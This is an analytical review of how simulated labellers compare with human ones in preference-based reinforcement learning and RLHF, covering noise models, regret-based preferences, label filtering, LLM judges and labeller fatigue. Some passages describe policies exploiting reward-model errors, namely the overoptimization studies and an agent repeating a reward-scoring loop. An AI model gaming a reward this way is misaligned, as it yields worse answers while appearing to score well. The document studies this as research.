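Reversing 10% of the labels lowered PEBBLE's score by 15% on Walker and 53% on Quadruped, but had almost no effect on the hammer task, where results varied so much between runs that small differences mean little. Reversing 30% lowered the score by more than half on every task. Myopia lowered it by 13% on Walker and had no measurable effect on the other tasks. These comparisons are approximate because Cheng and colleagues don't state how many queries were used for the first four columns.

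### Random and systematic error

Suppose a labeller would choose A with probability p, but reverses a fraction e of all answers at random. The recorded label favours A if the labeller chose A and didn't slip, or chose B and did. The probability of a label for A is therefore

p′ = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = (1 − 2e)p + e.

Subtracting one half from both sides gives p′ − ½ = (1 − 2e)(p − ½). While e is below one half, p′ stays on the same side of one half as p, so a large enough set of labels still favours the right segment. The reversals only weaken the signal, leaving 80% of the original lean when e is 10% and 40% when e is 30%. For close pairs, reaching the same confidence takes roughly 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels, or about 1.6 times as many at 10%, 6 times at 30% and 100 times at 45%.

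Christiano and colleagues assume that labellers answer at random 10% of the time. This gives the same formula with e = 0.05, since half of random answers are right by chance. Lee and colleagues built an equivalent assumption into PEBBLE's training and tested it with the mistaken labeller on Walker, but the gains were marginal.

Random error also averages out less well in practice than the formula suggests. On the button task, PEBBLE succeeded 22% of the time with 10,000 labels, about 80% of them correct. Doubling the number of labels raised this only to 26%, probably because each label concerns a different pair of clips, so no pair gets a majority vote. Errors have to average out across similar pairs inside the reward model, and a neural network can memorise individual wrong answers instead. Doubling the labels helped far more on Walker, where it raised the score from 230 to 431 at a reversal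 rate of 30%.

A systematic error works differently. Suppose the labeller is drawn to some visible feature of the clips, such as long strides. If f(A) measures how much of the feature segment A contains and b is the strength of the attraction, the labeller compares the segments by

R(A) − R(B) + b(f(A) − f(B)).

If B shows more of the feature and the attraction is worth 2 points, the difference changes from 1 to −1, and the probability of choosing A falls from 0.73 to 0.27. A then wins about 27 times in a hundred labels and about 2,700 times in ten thousand, so extra labels give the reward model stronger evidence for the wrong answer.

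If the feature can be scored step by step, as a reward can, these labels look exactly like those of an unbiased labeller whose reward function includes that feature. So it is impossible to tell from the labels alone whether the labeller has made an error or has different tastes, such as the dislike of a crouched gait in the last section.

B-Pref has no labeller that favours a type of behaviour. The nearest is its myopic labeller, which gives more weight to the end of a clip. Clips can start anywhere in an episode, so the same movement may come early in one clip and late in another, and much of the bias should cancel out. Rewards in a steady walk also change little over a clip, so the end is a fair sample of the rest. Both facts may explain why myopia did so little damage. It would matter more in a task where a clip can start badly and end well.

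### Where the faults came from

Lindner and El-Assady (2022), in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, call B-Pref a promising step, but object that its simulations are based on neither human data nor research on cognitive biases. The title refers to the usual model of a noisy labeller, who makes mistakes but is never biased. For two options, this model is the Bradley–Terry formula.

They argue that human feedback varies by person and setting and changes over time. A doctor, for example, may examine an AI system's output more carefully than someone using a phone assistant. A B-Pref labeller has the same faults from the first query to the last and answers every kind of question in the same way.

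The factual part of the criticism is correct. Lee and colleagues justify each fault with a plausible remark, such as that people may remember the end of a clip best, and they concede that no single fault may match real behaviour exactly. The benchmark's 10% error rate also looks low, since Metcalf and colleagues' crowd disagreed with the oracle far more often, though partly because people could call ties.

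But Lindner and El-Assady's position paper has no experiments, so it can't show that more realistic faults would change conclusions about algorithms. They also credit B-Pref with "systematic mistakes", which is slightly too generous because its mistaken labeller errs at random.

### Do people add up rewards?

Every B-Pref labeller compares sums of the rewards earned within each clip, weighted or not. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, tested this assumption against human choices. Their alternative is that people judge how far the agent's decisions fell short of the best available ones, a quantity called regret. When actions have predictable results, it is

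regret(A) = V(start of A) − [R(A) + V(end of A)],

where V is the most reward an agent could still collect from a given situation. The preference formula keeps its shape, but regret replaces return:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(regret(B) − regret(A)))).

Suppose an agent loses one point per step until it reaches a goal five steps away. In the first clip it takes two steps towards the goal, and in the second it takes two steps away. Both clips have a return of −2, so the usual model predicts that people will choose each one half the time. The agent makes no mistakes in the first clip, so that clip's regret is zero. The second clip ends seven steps from the goal, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. The regret model predicts that people will choose the first clip 98% of the time.

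Knox and colleagues also describe two driving clips. In the first, a car speeds towards a brick wall, and the clip ends just before the crash. In the second, a car avoids a crash but gets scraped. The first clip has the higher return because nothing bad has happened yet, but most people would presumably prefer the second.

The regret model suggests another explanation for seemingly myopic behaviour. Segment A's rewards fall at each step and total 4 points, while B's rise and total 3. If both segments start in the same situation, but an agent could still earn 2 points from the end of A and 6 from the end of B, the totals become 6 and 9, and A has only a 5% chance of being preferred under the regret model. The choice of B doesn't by itself show whether the labeller is short-sighted, as in B-Pref, or is looking further ahead than the oracle does.

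To compare the two models, Knox and colleagues collected human preferences in a grid world, a simple simulated map that the agent crosses square by square. Regret predicted people's choices better than summed reward did, and agents trained with the regret model tended to score higher on the task's true reward. This is stronger evidence about human labelling than there is for any of the errors B-Pref simulates, but it comes from one simple task in which actions had predictable results. The regret model also assumes that people recognise good decisions, which is less likely when they know little about the task.

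Knox and colleagues also prove that the summed-reward model can leave the right behaviour undetermined even with unlimited data, for instance when the labels contain no noise. Suppose an agent can take 1 point for certain or a half chance of a prize, and each clip shows a single step. An oracle ranks a clip that wins the prize above one that earns the certain point whether the prize is worth 1.5 points or 3, but the gamble is the better choice only if the prize is worth 3. A stochastic labeller would sometimes reverse that ranking, and how often it did so would reveal the size of the prize. Under the same ideal conditions, regret-based preferences always identify a reward function with the right optimal behaviour.

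Most algorithms are designed on the assumption that people judge by summed reward. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens if people judge by regret instead. The optimal advantage is a score of zero for the best action in a situation and a negative score for any other. A segment's regret is the sum of these scores with the sign reversed, so an algorithm designed for summed reward will learn the advantage and treat it as reward. This does no harm if the advantage is learned perfectly, because only an agent that always acts optimally avoids losing points. But small errors can do serious harm. If a loop of actions scores slightly above zero, the agent gains by repeating it forever.

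Researchers may be able to influence which model people follow. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, and that training or the labelling interface can push them towards one. Christiano and colleagues' written rule for Hopper, which ranked movement to the right first, may have had this effect. Distance covered is a sum over the clip, so contractors who followed the rule behaved much as the usual model assumes.

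### Filtering out wrong labels

Researchers can try to make algorithms less sensitive to mistakes instead of simulating people more accurately. Cheng and colleagues' method, RIME, builds on PEBBLE and checks for labels to which the reward model assigns a low probability.

In RIME, as in PEBBLE, the agent explores before any labels arrive, earning an artificial reward for reaching situations unlike those it has already seen. PEBBLE then starts its reward model from scratch, and performance drops when noisy labels come in. RIME instead uses the exploration phase to train the reward model to predict the artificial reward, which gives it a better starting point.

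After each round of queries, RIME gives every label a surprise score, the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model assigned to the labeller's choice. For a definite choice, this equals the cross-entropy loss. RIME keeps labels that score below a lower threshold and reverses those that score above about 6.9, which means the reward model gave the choice a probability of less than one in a thousand. It leaves out the labels in between, trains the reward model on the rest, and sorts all the labels again.

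RIME derives the lower threshold from a bound on the loss for correct labels. If that loss is at most ρ, the reward model gives the right answer a probability of at least exp(−ρ). A wrong label therefore has a probability of at most 1 − exp(−ρ), and its surprise score is at least −log(1 − exp(−ρ)). In the first section's example, a label for A has a loss of 0.31. If no correct label has a higher loss, every wrong label must score at least 1.31, and a threshold at that point separates the two. RIME estimates ρ from the labels it accepted in the previous update. It also adds a margin, which it gradually reduces, to avoid rejecting correct labels just because the agent has started to do something new.

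RIME assumes that a surprising label is wrong. That suits an oracle whose answers are occasionally reversed, but a Bradley–Terry labeller's occasional votes for the less preferred option are informative, not wrong. RIME also depends on the reward model being mostly right. If labellers share a systematic bias, the reward model will learn it, and RIME may then discard or reverse correct labels because they contradict the model.

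When labels are reversed at random, RIME does much better than PEBBLE on some tasks. Averaged over five error rates, RIME scored 838 on Walker against 692 for PEBBLE, and it succeeded 86% of the time on the button task against 50%. The two were level on Cheetah, a running robot. A simpler filter that discards the labels with the highest loss came close to RIME on some tasks. On Quadruped with 30% of labels reversed, the filter scored 295, against 301 for RIME and 125 for PEBBLE, but Cheng and colleagues had set it to discard up to 30% of labels, which happened to match the error rate. On Walker with 45% of labels reversed, RIME scored 164, and ten times as many labels raised that only to 313.

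Cheng and colleagues tested RIME on human labels once. Five students with no background in robotics taught the Hopper robot to do backflips, knowing only the goal. Each student trained one agent with RIME and one with PEBBLE, using 100 labels per agent. The researchers shuffled the two agents' clips together so the students couldn't tell which algorithm they were training. With RIME, Hopper did much better and learned to do several backflips in a row.

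The blind design makes the comparison between the algorithms fair, but five people and one task are too few to establish how large the advantage is in general. Nearly 40% of the students' labels disagreed with a reward function that experts had written for the backflip. RIME still succeeded with a hundred labels, whereas in simulation it failed on Cheetah at a 40% error rate even with thousands. The tasks differ, but the students' errors were probably less harmful than random ones. They may have fallen mostly on close pairs, where a wrong label does little harm, or the students may have consistently valued something that the experts' function leaves out. Cheng and colleagues say that the difference between human noise and B-Pref's models needs more study.

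### Errors that depend on the clips

If people err mostly on close pairs, one error rate for all queries is the wrong model. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, make the error rate e in the formula above a function of the two clips. One version makes errors more likely when the clips look alike, and another when they differ greatly in the forces at the robot's joints, because violent movement is hard to judge. A third reverses the labels on the pairs to which the reward model gives the closest scores.

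Li and colleagues applied these errors to a program's labels at overall rates of 10% to 40%. In some settings RIME did significantly worse than with random reversals, and in most settings algorithms with no filter could beat it. This is probably because the reward model can learn errors that follow a pattern, and the wrong labels then no longer conflict with its predictions. But the effect depends on the pattern. On Walker, RIME did better with errors tied to joint forces than with random ones, and its advantage grew with the error rate.

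These labellers may also err more often than people do when two clips are hard to tell apart. A person who can't tell them apart will guess, and be right half the time. The labeller in the third version is wrong about every one of the closest pairs, and in the version based on similarity, the chance of error can reach 100% when two clips are nearly identical. Once the error rate for a pair passes one half, most labels for that pair favour the wrong clip, and the error becomes systematic. The models are based on intuitions about where people go wrong, so they share the weakness that Lindner and El-Assady found in B-Pref.

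*PB²* (Driss, Davey and Akrour, 2025) uses a milder version, in which the labeller chooses at random whenever two returns differ by less than a set percentage of the larger one. Its method trains three agents together and rewards two of them for behaving in recognisably different ways, provided they still perform nearly as well as the third, so that queries compare clips that are easier to tell apart. With perfect labels, PB² scored about the same as QPA, which queries only the current agent's behaviour. But when the labeller guessed on pairs whose returns were within 10% of each other, PB² scored about 750 on Walker, QPA about 400 and PEBBLE about 350.

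The fault looks small but causes large losses, probably because most clips of an agent that has learned to walk earn nearly the same return. A 10% threshold can therefore make far more than 10% of the labels random. B-Pref's indifferent labeller has a similar threshold but marks such pairs as equal instead of guessing, and PEBBLE did slightly better with it than with the oracle. The two sets of experiments aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that letting people answer "equal" helps more than one might expect.

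The choice of labeller also affects advice about which queries to ask. On Quadruped, Lee and colleagues found that an algorithm learned most from the pairs of clips its reward model was least sure about. With the indifferent labeller, these queries produced more ties than those chosen by other rules, but still led to higher returns. A person who has to pick one clip, or doesn't notice that the two are equally good, would give many random answers to the same queries. The rule that looks best with a labeller who recognises ties could therefore be a poor choice for such a person.

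Measuring how often people err at each gap in return would replace these guesses with data. This requires several answers to the same query, which Metcalf and colleagues collected from a crowd. A simulated labeller could then reproduce the measured error rates on a benchmark task, although it would also reproduce any difference between what the crowd prefers and what the benchmark rewards.

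## How far can simulated labellers stand in for people in training language models?

Researchers who train language models have no benchmark reward to base a simulated labeller on. Instead, they either treat a large reward model as the truth and use it to label data for a smaller one, or ask a language model to choose between answers as a person would.

### A reward model as the truth

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a simulated labeller to study what happens when a policy trains too hard against a reward model. The policy's score from the reward model keeps rising while its answers get worse. Plotting this with human labellers would take a huge number of labels, because every point on the curve needs an accurate estimate of answer quality.

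Gao and colleagues took a reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on those labels. They then optimised responses against the proxies, either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Finally, they scored the results with the gold model.

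To measure the amount of optimisation, they used the KL divergence, which grows as the policy's responses move away from those of the starting model. If d is its square root and the starting gold score is zero, the gold score follows

best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d),

where α reflects the early gains and β the later losses. For illustration, let α be 1 and β be 0.25. Choosing the best of 6 responses then gives a gold score of about 0.75, and the score peaks at 1 with about 150 responses. With 22,000 responses it is back to 0.75, although the proxy's own score is higher than ever. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it still held when they extended the experiment to 60,000. They also found that proxies of every size did little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons.

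This precision depends on some large assumptions. The gold model was an oracle labeller. Gao and colleagues tried sampling its choices with some randomness, but the results were noisier, so they went back to fixed choices. An answer that exploits an error in the gold model counts as good, so the study leaves out the gap between what labellers choose and what people want, including cases where an answer only looks right. The proxies and the gold model were all built on GPT-3 models, so they probably share errors that a person would not make. The decline might start sooner with people as the judges.

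Researchers still use this substitute. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, use a gold model with 70 billion parameters to label data for proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. Others add the kinds of fault that B-Pref introduced for robots. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) samples choices from the Bradley–Terry formula, using scores from a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro. It argues that because this model is much larger than the policies being trained, its choices are complex enough to make the results more likely to carry over to people. The difference in size makes the simulated labeller hard to imitate, but human choices may be complex in a different way.

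*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) records a tie whenever two scores are close. It sets the threshold so that about 27.5% of comparisons are ties, roughly the rate on Arena, a public site where users compare chatbots. This matches how often people call ties, but they may do so on quite different pairs.

### A language model in the labeller's place

The other substitute is a prompted language model, which needs no gold score. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) prompted commercial models such as GPT-4 to compare pairs of responses, so that researchers could develop methods on simulated labels and then train the final system on human ones. A thousand simulated comparisons cost $6, against $300 for crowdworkers.

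A single GPT-4 prompt agreed with people about as often as people agreed with one another (65% against 66%), but its answers varied too little. Dubois and colleagues therefore built 13 simulated labellers from different models and prompts to imitate disagreement between people. They also reversed 25% of the answers at random to imitate one person's inconsistency. These reversals halve the lean towards the better response, by the formula in the last section.

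When the researchers trained on human labels, the quality of the answers rose and then fell as optimisation continued. Training on labels from the noisy simulated pool reproduced this decline, known as over-optimisation, but training on labels from a single GPT-4 labeller did not. The single labeller also made best-of-1,024 sampling look much better than PPO, the usual reinforcement-learning algorithm for language models, whereas people preferred PPO. Dubois and colleagues suggest that inconsistent labels make the reward model worse and so easier to exploit. Inconsistency can't be the only cause of over-optimisation, since Gao and colleagues observed it with perfectly consistent labels.

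To check the simulator, Dubois and colleagues ran the whole process twice, once with simulated labels and evaluation and once with crowdworkers providing both. They scored each system by its win rate, the percentage of comparisons in which its answer beat that of Davinci003, an older OpenAI model. The table shows the six systems they trained and tested both ways.

| Method | Simulated win rate | Human win rate |
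|---|---|---|
| PPO | 46.8 | 55.1 |
| Best-of-1,024 | 45.0 | 50.7 |
| Expert iteration (imitates best-of-n answers) | 41.9 | 45.7 |
| Imitation of 52,000 examples | 39.2 | 40.7 |
| Imitation of 10,000 examples | 36.7 | 44.3 |
| Binary FeedME (imitates preferred answers) | 36.6 | 37.9 |

The two rankings differ only in the order of the two plain imitation models. The Spearman correlation between the rankings is 0.94, where 1 means they are identical. Dubois and colleagues' headline figure of 0.98 also includes four systems they did not train, such as GPT-4 and the original LLaMA model. These four differ so much in quality that almost any judge would rank them correctly.

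The plain imitation models didn't learn from preferences either, so only four of the methods test whether simulated labels can replace human ones in training. Those four ranked in the same order whether the labels were simulated or human, which would happen by chance about 4% of the time. This is good evidence, but it covers few methods, one 7-billion-parameter starting model and simple instructions. The crowdworkers also had to pass a test of agreement with the researchers' labels, so they were probably more alike than labellers usually are.

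### Do simulated people choose as real people do?

A more recent and much larger check, *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), brought back 530 participants from 52 countries who had rated chatbots two years earlier. Each participant talked to four models without knowing which was which and then ranked them. The researchers also had GPT-4o play each participant, based on the person's demographics and written descriptions of their values and what they wanted from AI. In one version, GPT-4o read the participant's own conversations and ranked the models. In the other, it held its own conversations with the models before ranking them.

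| Source of the ranking | Picks the participant's favourite | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| The participant's own ratings | 68.8% | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o, reading the participant's conversations | 40.1% | 0.22 |
| GPT-4o, holding its own conversations | 32.3% | 0.11 |
| Guessing | 25% | 0 |

Kendall's tau is 1 when two rankings are the same and averages 0 when one of them is random. The first row compares the ratings and ranking that a participant gave in the same session, so it sets a demanding standard, but GPT-4o still scored closer to random guessing than to that standard, especially when it held the conversations itself.

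When the researchers pooled all the rankings, however, the estimated strengths of the four models correlated at 0.98 or 0.99 with estimates from people's rankings. Individual errors average out in pooled rankings as long as the simulated choices lean slightly in the right direction. A high correlation is also fairly easy to reach with only four models. The version given real conversations reversed the top two models, one fine-tuned on each person's preferences and one on everybody's, though people barely separated them either. A simulator like this can identify a clearly better model, but it is a poor test of whether a system has adapted to one person.

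Kirk and colleagues found other differences that don't show up in a ranking. The simulated users talked about different topics than real users did, were much more like one another, and were more influenced by an answer's position on the screen. They favoured longer and more flattering answers about as much as real users did.

Models newer than GPT-4o have not clearly solved the problem. *How Well Can LLMs Simulate Real Learner Evaluations of Educational Feedback?* (2026) compared simulated ratings with those of individual learners. The correlation was around 0.1 for many models without examples in the prompt, and the best result with examples was 0.479, from Gemini 3.5 Flash.

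### Human and AI labels for the same money

Developers may not care whether AI labels predict individual people's preferences if the labels train a good model. According to Liu and colleagues, earlier results suggest that AI feedback can match human feedback on summarisation and dialogue. Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online book on RLHF, describes collecting human preferences as costly and hard to organise, which is why many new teams use AI feedback or ready-made reward models instead. Nobody outside the companies that train the latest models knows what mix of human and AI labels those models use.

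Comparisons of this kind usually use the same number of examples from each source, although human examples cost far more. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) instead gave each source the same budget. Its "synthetic" data is AI feedback in the sense used here. A language model with 8 billion parameters wrote the conversations, playing users with invented personas, and produced two answers for each. A second model, Qwen-3-32B, compared each pair 32 times in random order, and the majority vote became the label.

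Simulated feedback cost about 1 cent per example for helpfulness and 2 cents for summarisation. Banerjee and colleagues estimated that an example labelled by a person costs $1.30, based on what an earlier project had paid crowdworkers.

| Budget | Human examples | AI examples, helpfulness | AI examples, summarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 76 | about 9,800 | about 5,200 |
| $400 | 307 | about 39,000 | about 21,000 |
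| $1,000 | 769 | about 98,000 | about 52,000 |
| $13,000 | 10,000 | not tested | not tested |

The researchers trained Olmo-3-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B on each kind of data. They first fine-tuned each model to imitate the preferred answers, then trained it on the pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b acted as the judge, comparing reference answers with the trained models' answers to 2,048 test prompts.

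Most of the improvement from AI data came within the first few hundred dollars of spending, and then results levelled off. Olmo's helpfulness win rate fell from 88% to 79% at $1,000, while the share of its answers that broke off mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%. Human data from HelpSteer3, a set of comparisons made by instructed labellers, had little effect at the same budgets. At $13,000, it overtook the best AI result on helpfulness for Llama and Qwen, but not for Olmo.

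On summarisation, models trained on human data never did as well as those trained on AI data. Llama reached a win rate of 59% with $13,000 of human data and 72% with AI data. Qwen's win rate fell from 41% without training to 20% after 230 human examples, and reached only 53% after 12,000. Splitting $13,000 between the two sources, with 95% to 99% going to human data, generally did worse than using the better source alone.

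These results favour AI data for a team with $500, but they don't show how much of the advantage comes from the labels. The two kinds of data differ in their answers as well as in the judgements of those answers, and every model was first trained to imitate the preferred answers. Some of the advantage may therefore come from the model that wrote the AI answers. Banerjee and colleagues could test this by having people and Qwen-3-32B label the same pairs of answers, then training a model on each set of labels.

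The number of examples also complicates the claim that AI data levels off while human data keeps improving. On helpfulness, $400 of AI data contains about 39,000 examples, nearly four times as many as the largest human set, and human data might also level off at that size.

The price of human labels also matters. Banerjee and colleagues found the same overall pattern at prices from $1.00 to $1.60, but Dubois and colleagues paid only about 30 cents per comparison in 2023. At that price, the 10,000 human examples would cost $3,000 instead of $13,000. The tasks aren't equivalent, though, because Dubois and colleagues' crowdworkers only chose between two short answers. Specialist labellers could cost much more than $1.30 per example.

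### A weak human source

The choice of human data made a large difference. Models trained on Stanford Human Preferences (SHP) did worse on helpfulness than the same models without that training. SHP's preferences are inferred from Reddit scores rather than labelled for the purpose. One comment counts as better than another if it was posted later but still has a higher score. Reddit votes also reward jokes and visibility, and forum comments don't read like an assistant's answers.

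Banerjee and colleagues tried to improve SHP by keeping only four question-and-answer forums, using one pair per post and requiring the winning comment to have more than twice the other's score. These filters did not close the gap. They also report middling results for Anthropic's helpfulness data, but their appendix lists that dataset only as an evaluation set and a template, so it is unclear what they trained on.

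SHP's failure shows that data from people can be worse than no data, but it shows little about paid labellers. If a study had used SHP as its only human source, human feedback would have looked far worse than it does with HelpSteer3.

### Who judges the result?

All these win rates are based on a language model's judgements. The evaluation is partly circular if that model shares preferences with the one that labelled the AI data, because it will then favour models that have learned those preferences, whether or not people like the result.

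In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured a similar bias. They trained small "student" models on answers written by GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash or LLaMA 3.3, and used the same three models as judges. They then calculated how far a judge's win rate for its own student exceeded the average of two judges' win rates for that student, as a percentage of the average. If GPT-4o gives its student 60% and Gemini gives the same student 40%, the average is 50% and GPT-4o's excess is 20%. Between GPT-4o and Gemini, the mean excess was 24% for one type of student and 28% for another, but between GPT-4o and LLaMA it was close to zero, so the bias depends on the pair of models.

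Banerjee and colleagues avoided the most obvious form of this problem by using different model families for the writer, the labeller and the judge. They also compared the judge with a newer model, Qwen3.8-27B, which agreed with it on 84% of helpfulness comparisons and 66% of summarisation comparisons. But the newer model belongs to the same family as the labeller, so this check doesn't rule out shared preferences among the models.

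Their check against people was small. Two of the authors labelled 50 comparisons per task, following the judge's instructions.

| Pair | Helpfulness | Summarisation |
|---|---|---|
| Author 1 and author 2 | 80% (kappa 0.58) | 60% (kappa 0.21) |
| Author 1 and judge | 72% (kappa 0.43) | 78% (kappa 0.56) |
| Author 2 and judge | 76% (kappa 0.50) | 66% (kappa 0.30) |

Banerjee and colleagues conclude that the judge agrees with each person roughly as often as the two people agree with each other. On summarisation, that is a low bar, because the two people, both authors, may have agreed little more often than chance would produce. With 50 items, an observed agreement of 60% is compatible with a true rate of about 46% to 74%. If two people who know the project can't agree on the better summary, the judge's agreement with either of them doesn't show what readers in general would prefer.

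Consistent votes don't show that a simulated labeller agrees with people. Qwen-3-32B's individual votes matched its majority choice about 90% of the time. But in Tiwari's *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), two small judges gave identical scores on all three attempts for more than 92% of answers, while their scores correlated at only 0.28 and 0.34 with those of nine people. That study used 300 answers from a very weak model, so the figures may not apply to stronger judges.

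Average agreement also doesn't show the direction of the disagreements. Suppose readers like two models' answers equally, so each model beats the reference in 50 of 100 comparisons, and a judge disagrees with readers on 30 of each model's comparisons. For the model trained on AI labels, the judge turns 20 losses into wins and 10 wins into losses, which gives a win rate of 60%. For the model trained on human labels, it turns 10 losses into wins and 20 wins into losses, which gives 40%. The judge agrees with readers 70% of the time on both models but still creates a gap of 20 points between them.

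The summarisation instructions could produce such a lean. They make format and conciseness a condition for winning, so a summary that repeats itself or runs longer than the post should lose to a shorter, cleaner one, even if the shorter one covers somewhat less. Summaries from models trained on AI data averaged 92 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 213 from models trained on human data. Banerjee and colleagues point out that AI-trained models won despite giving shorter answers, which suggests that a preference for longer answers doesn't explain their success. This inference is reasonable for helpfulness, where the judge's instructions don't mention length, but short answers had an advantage in summarisation.

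A biased judge is unlikely to explain the whole result. At low budgets, human data barely improved the models on helpfulness, and models can't learn much from a few hundred examples. The results at $13,000 are more doubtful, because Llama's 13-point gap on summarisation is smaller than the gap in the example above.

A human evaluation could settle this by showing new participants one answer from each of the two best models, without saying which is which. About 500 comparisons would be enough to estimate the preference to within 4 or 5 percentage points. Dubois and colleagues paid crowdworkers $242 to evaluate one model on 805 instructions. Comparing the two data sources for all three base models on both tasks would take six evaluations, which at that price would cost about $1,450, compared with $13,000 for one set of human data.

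It would also need questions that test the participants' judgements. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) points out that a judge's agreement with people's answers is meaningless if those people have no real opinion on the content. Repeating some comparisons with different wording would help show which preferences are stable.

### Useful labels and realistic labels

AI labels could train models that people judge to be better without being a good simulation of human labels. Dubois and colleagues trained one model on consistent GPT-4 labels and another on noisy labels designed to resemble human ones. Crowdworkers gave the first a win rate of 50% and the second 43%, slightly below the 44% of the model before either kind of training. However, the noisy labels were better for predicting how training on human feedback would behave.

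If simulated labellers judged the same pairs of responses exactly as people do, their labels would train an equally good model. AI labels that trained a better one would have to differ from human labels in some way that affects training, perhaps by being more consistent. A researcher who tested an algorithm on those AI labels could then underestimate how hard it is for the algorithm to learn from human feedback.

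Banerjee and colleagues' experiment can't test such predictions because, unlike Dubois and colleagues', it uses only one training procedure, and the only human evaluation of the trained models is the authors' own 50 comparisons per task.

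## Do labellers tire, and what does that do to their labels?

People who compare clips or chatbot responses for hours probably get tired, but researchers have hardly measured how this affects their labels. Kaufmann and colleagues knew of no study of this in 2023, and there are still no reliable measurements for RLHF. There is better evidence from surveys, image labelling and sentiment labelling, though these tasks differ from choosing between two behaviours.

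The most direct figures published since then are weak. Du (2025), in *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation*, had 15 professional labellers compare pairs of language-model responses in three groups of five. Label quality reportedly fell by 0.08 per hour among labellers who picked the better response, by 0.06 among those who used a five-point scale, and by 0.03 among those who used sliders to show how far they supported and opposed each response. But the paper's formula for quality depends partly on the hesitation recorded by the sliders, which the other two groups didn't have, so it is unclear what those groups' figures measure. If the scale runs from 0 to 1, the first group would lose 0.64 over an eight-hour day, which seems far too much for professionals.

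Other studies of preferences mention fatigue without measuring its effect on labels. *FARPLS* (2024) presents a system for comparing clips of a robot arm. In preliminary sessions, some participants became bored and mentally exhausted, and one called the work "incredibly tedious". *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) tried to teach people to judge clips by regret, the measure of poor decisions that Knox and colleagues proposed. The teaching had no effect when participants also had to learn about a second task, and they reported trouble focusing. The paper suggests fatigue as a possible explanation, but the regret rule may instead have been too hard to apply to an unfamiliar task.

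### What tired people do

Survey researchers call it satisficing when people give a quick, acceptable answer instead of thinking the question through. One form is straightlining, or choosing the same option whatever the question. People also answer in ways that shorten the task. For example, a tired respondent may start saying "no" if "yes" keeps leading to follow-up questions. Kaufmann and colleagues cite Jeong and colleagues, who found severely altered answers late in a long task, and Hart and colleagues, who studied how tired respondents give biased answers to reduce the work they expect.

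The effect of such shortcuts on a reward model depends on how the labelling screen arranges the clips. If a labeller presses "left" without looking on a fifth of all queries and the program places the clips at random, the effect is the same as reversing 10% of the labels at random. If the newer policy's clip is always on the left, the same habit systematically favours the newer policy.

A labeller who presses "equal" to save effort trains the reward model to give good and bad clips similar scores. If the labeller declines to compare the clips, the pair yields no label. Tired people may decline close pairs most often, because those take the most effort. The remaining labels would then look reliable but contain little information about small differences.

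Tired labellers comparing two long responses from language models might judge them by length, layout or the first few lines. This error would be systematic, because some models write longer or tidier responses than others, so B-Pref's random reversals would simulate it poorly.

### Longer runs and lower agreement

The most detailed recent study of labelling over time is *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026), in which three students labelled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, their native language. After a training batch of 65 tweets, they worked through seven batches of 500, mostly choosing between positive, negative and neutral.

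Kappa fell from 0.92 in the first full batch to 0.60 in the last. The sharpest drop, from 0.82 to 0.64, came between the fourth and fifth batches. Abdulmumin and colleagues also measured runs, or unbroken sequences of the same label. The average run was about 1.4 to 1.5 labels long in the training batch and 1.7 to 1.9 in the last two batches. The increase was clearest for two of the students, who also produced more runs of at least five labels from the fifth batch onwards. Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret this as "autopilot" labelling, in which people stop considering each tweet separately.

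The run lengths are weaker evidence of tiredness than they seem, because careful labelling also produces runs of the same label. In the final dataset, about 15% of tweets are positive, 42% negative and 43% neutral. If the tweets come in random order, the chance that the next one has the same label is 0.15² + 0.42² + 0.43², or 0.38, and the average run is 1 / (1 − 0.38), or about 1.6. The late runs are only slightly longer than this. If a batch contained just 5% positive tweets, with the rest split evenly between negative and neutral, the average would be 1.8 even if the labellers stayed focused. The early figure is also uncertain because it comes from only 65 tweets.

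Something other than fatigue could also explain the fall in agreement. The best predictor of agreement was how much time passed between the first and last student labelling the same tweet.

| Time between first and last label | Tweets | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 901 | 0.98 |
| 1 to 60 minutes | 120 | 0.80 |
| 1 hour to 1 day | 386 | 0.80 |
| Over 1 day | 2,148 | 0.65 |

Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that people who label a tweet at about the same time have similar energy levels and similar ideas about borderline cases. They also note that the later batches overlapped with tests and deadlines, when the students spread their work over more days.

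But a kappa of 0.98 is very high for a task in which the line between negative and neutral is often unclear. The students typically took between 9 and 20 seconds per tweet, so to stay within a minute of one another they must have labelled hundreds of tweets almost in step. The software hid their labels from one another, but if they were sitting together, they may have talked about the tweets. If they did, the early agreement was too high, and the later figures may be closer to what three people working independently would produce. It's impossible to tell from the data how much of the decline comes from this and how much from tiredness.

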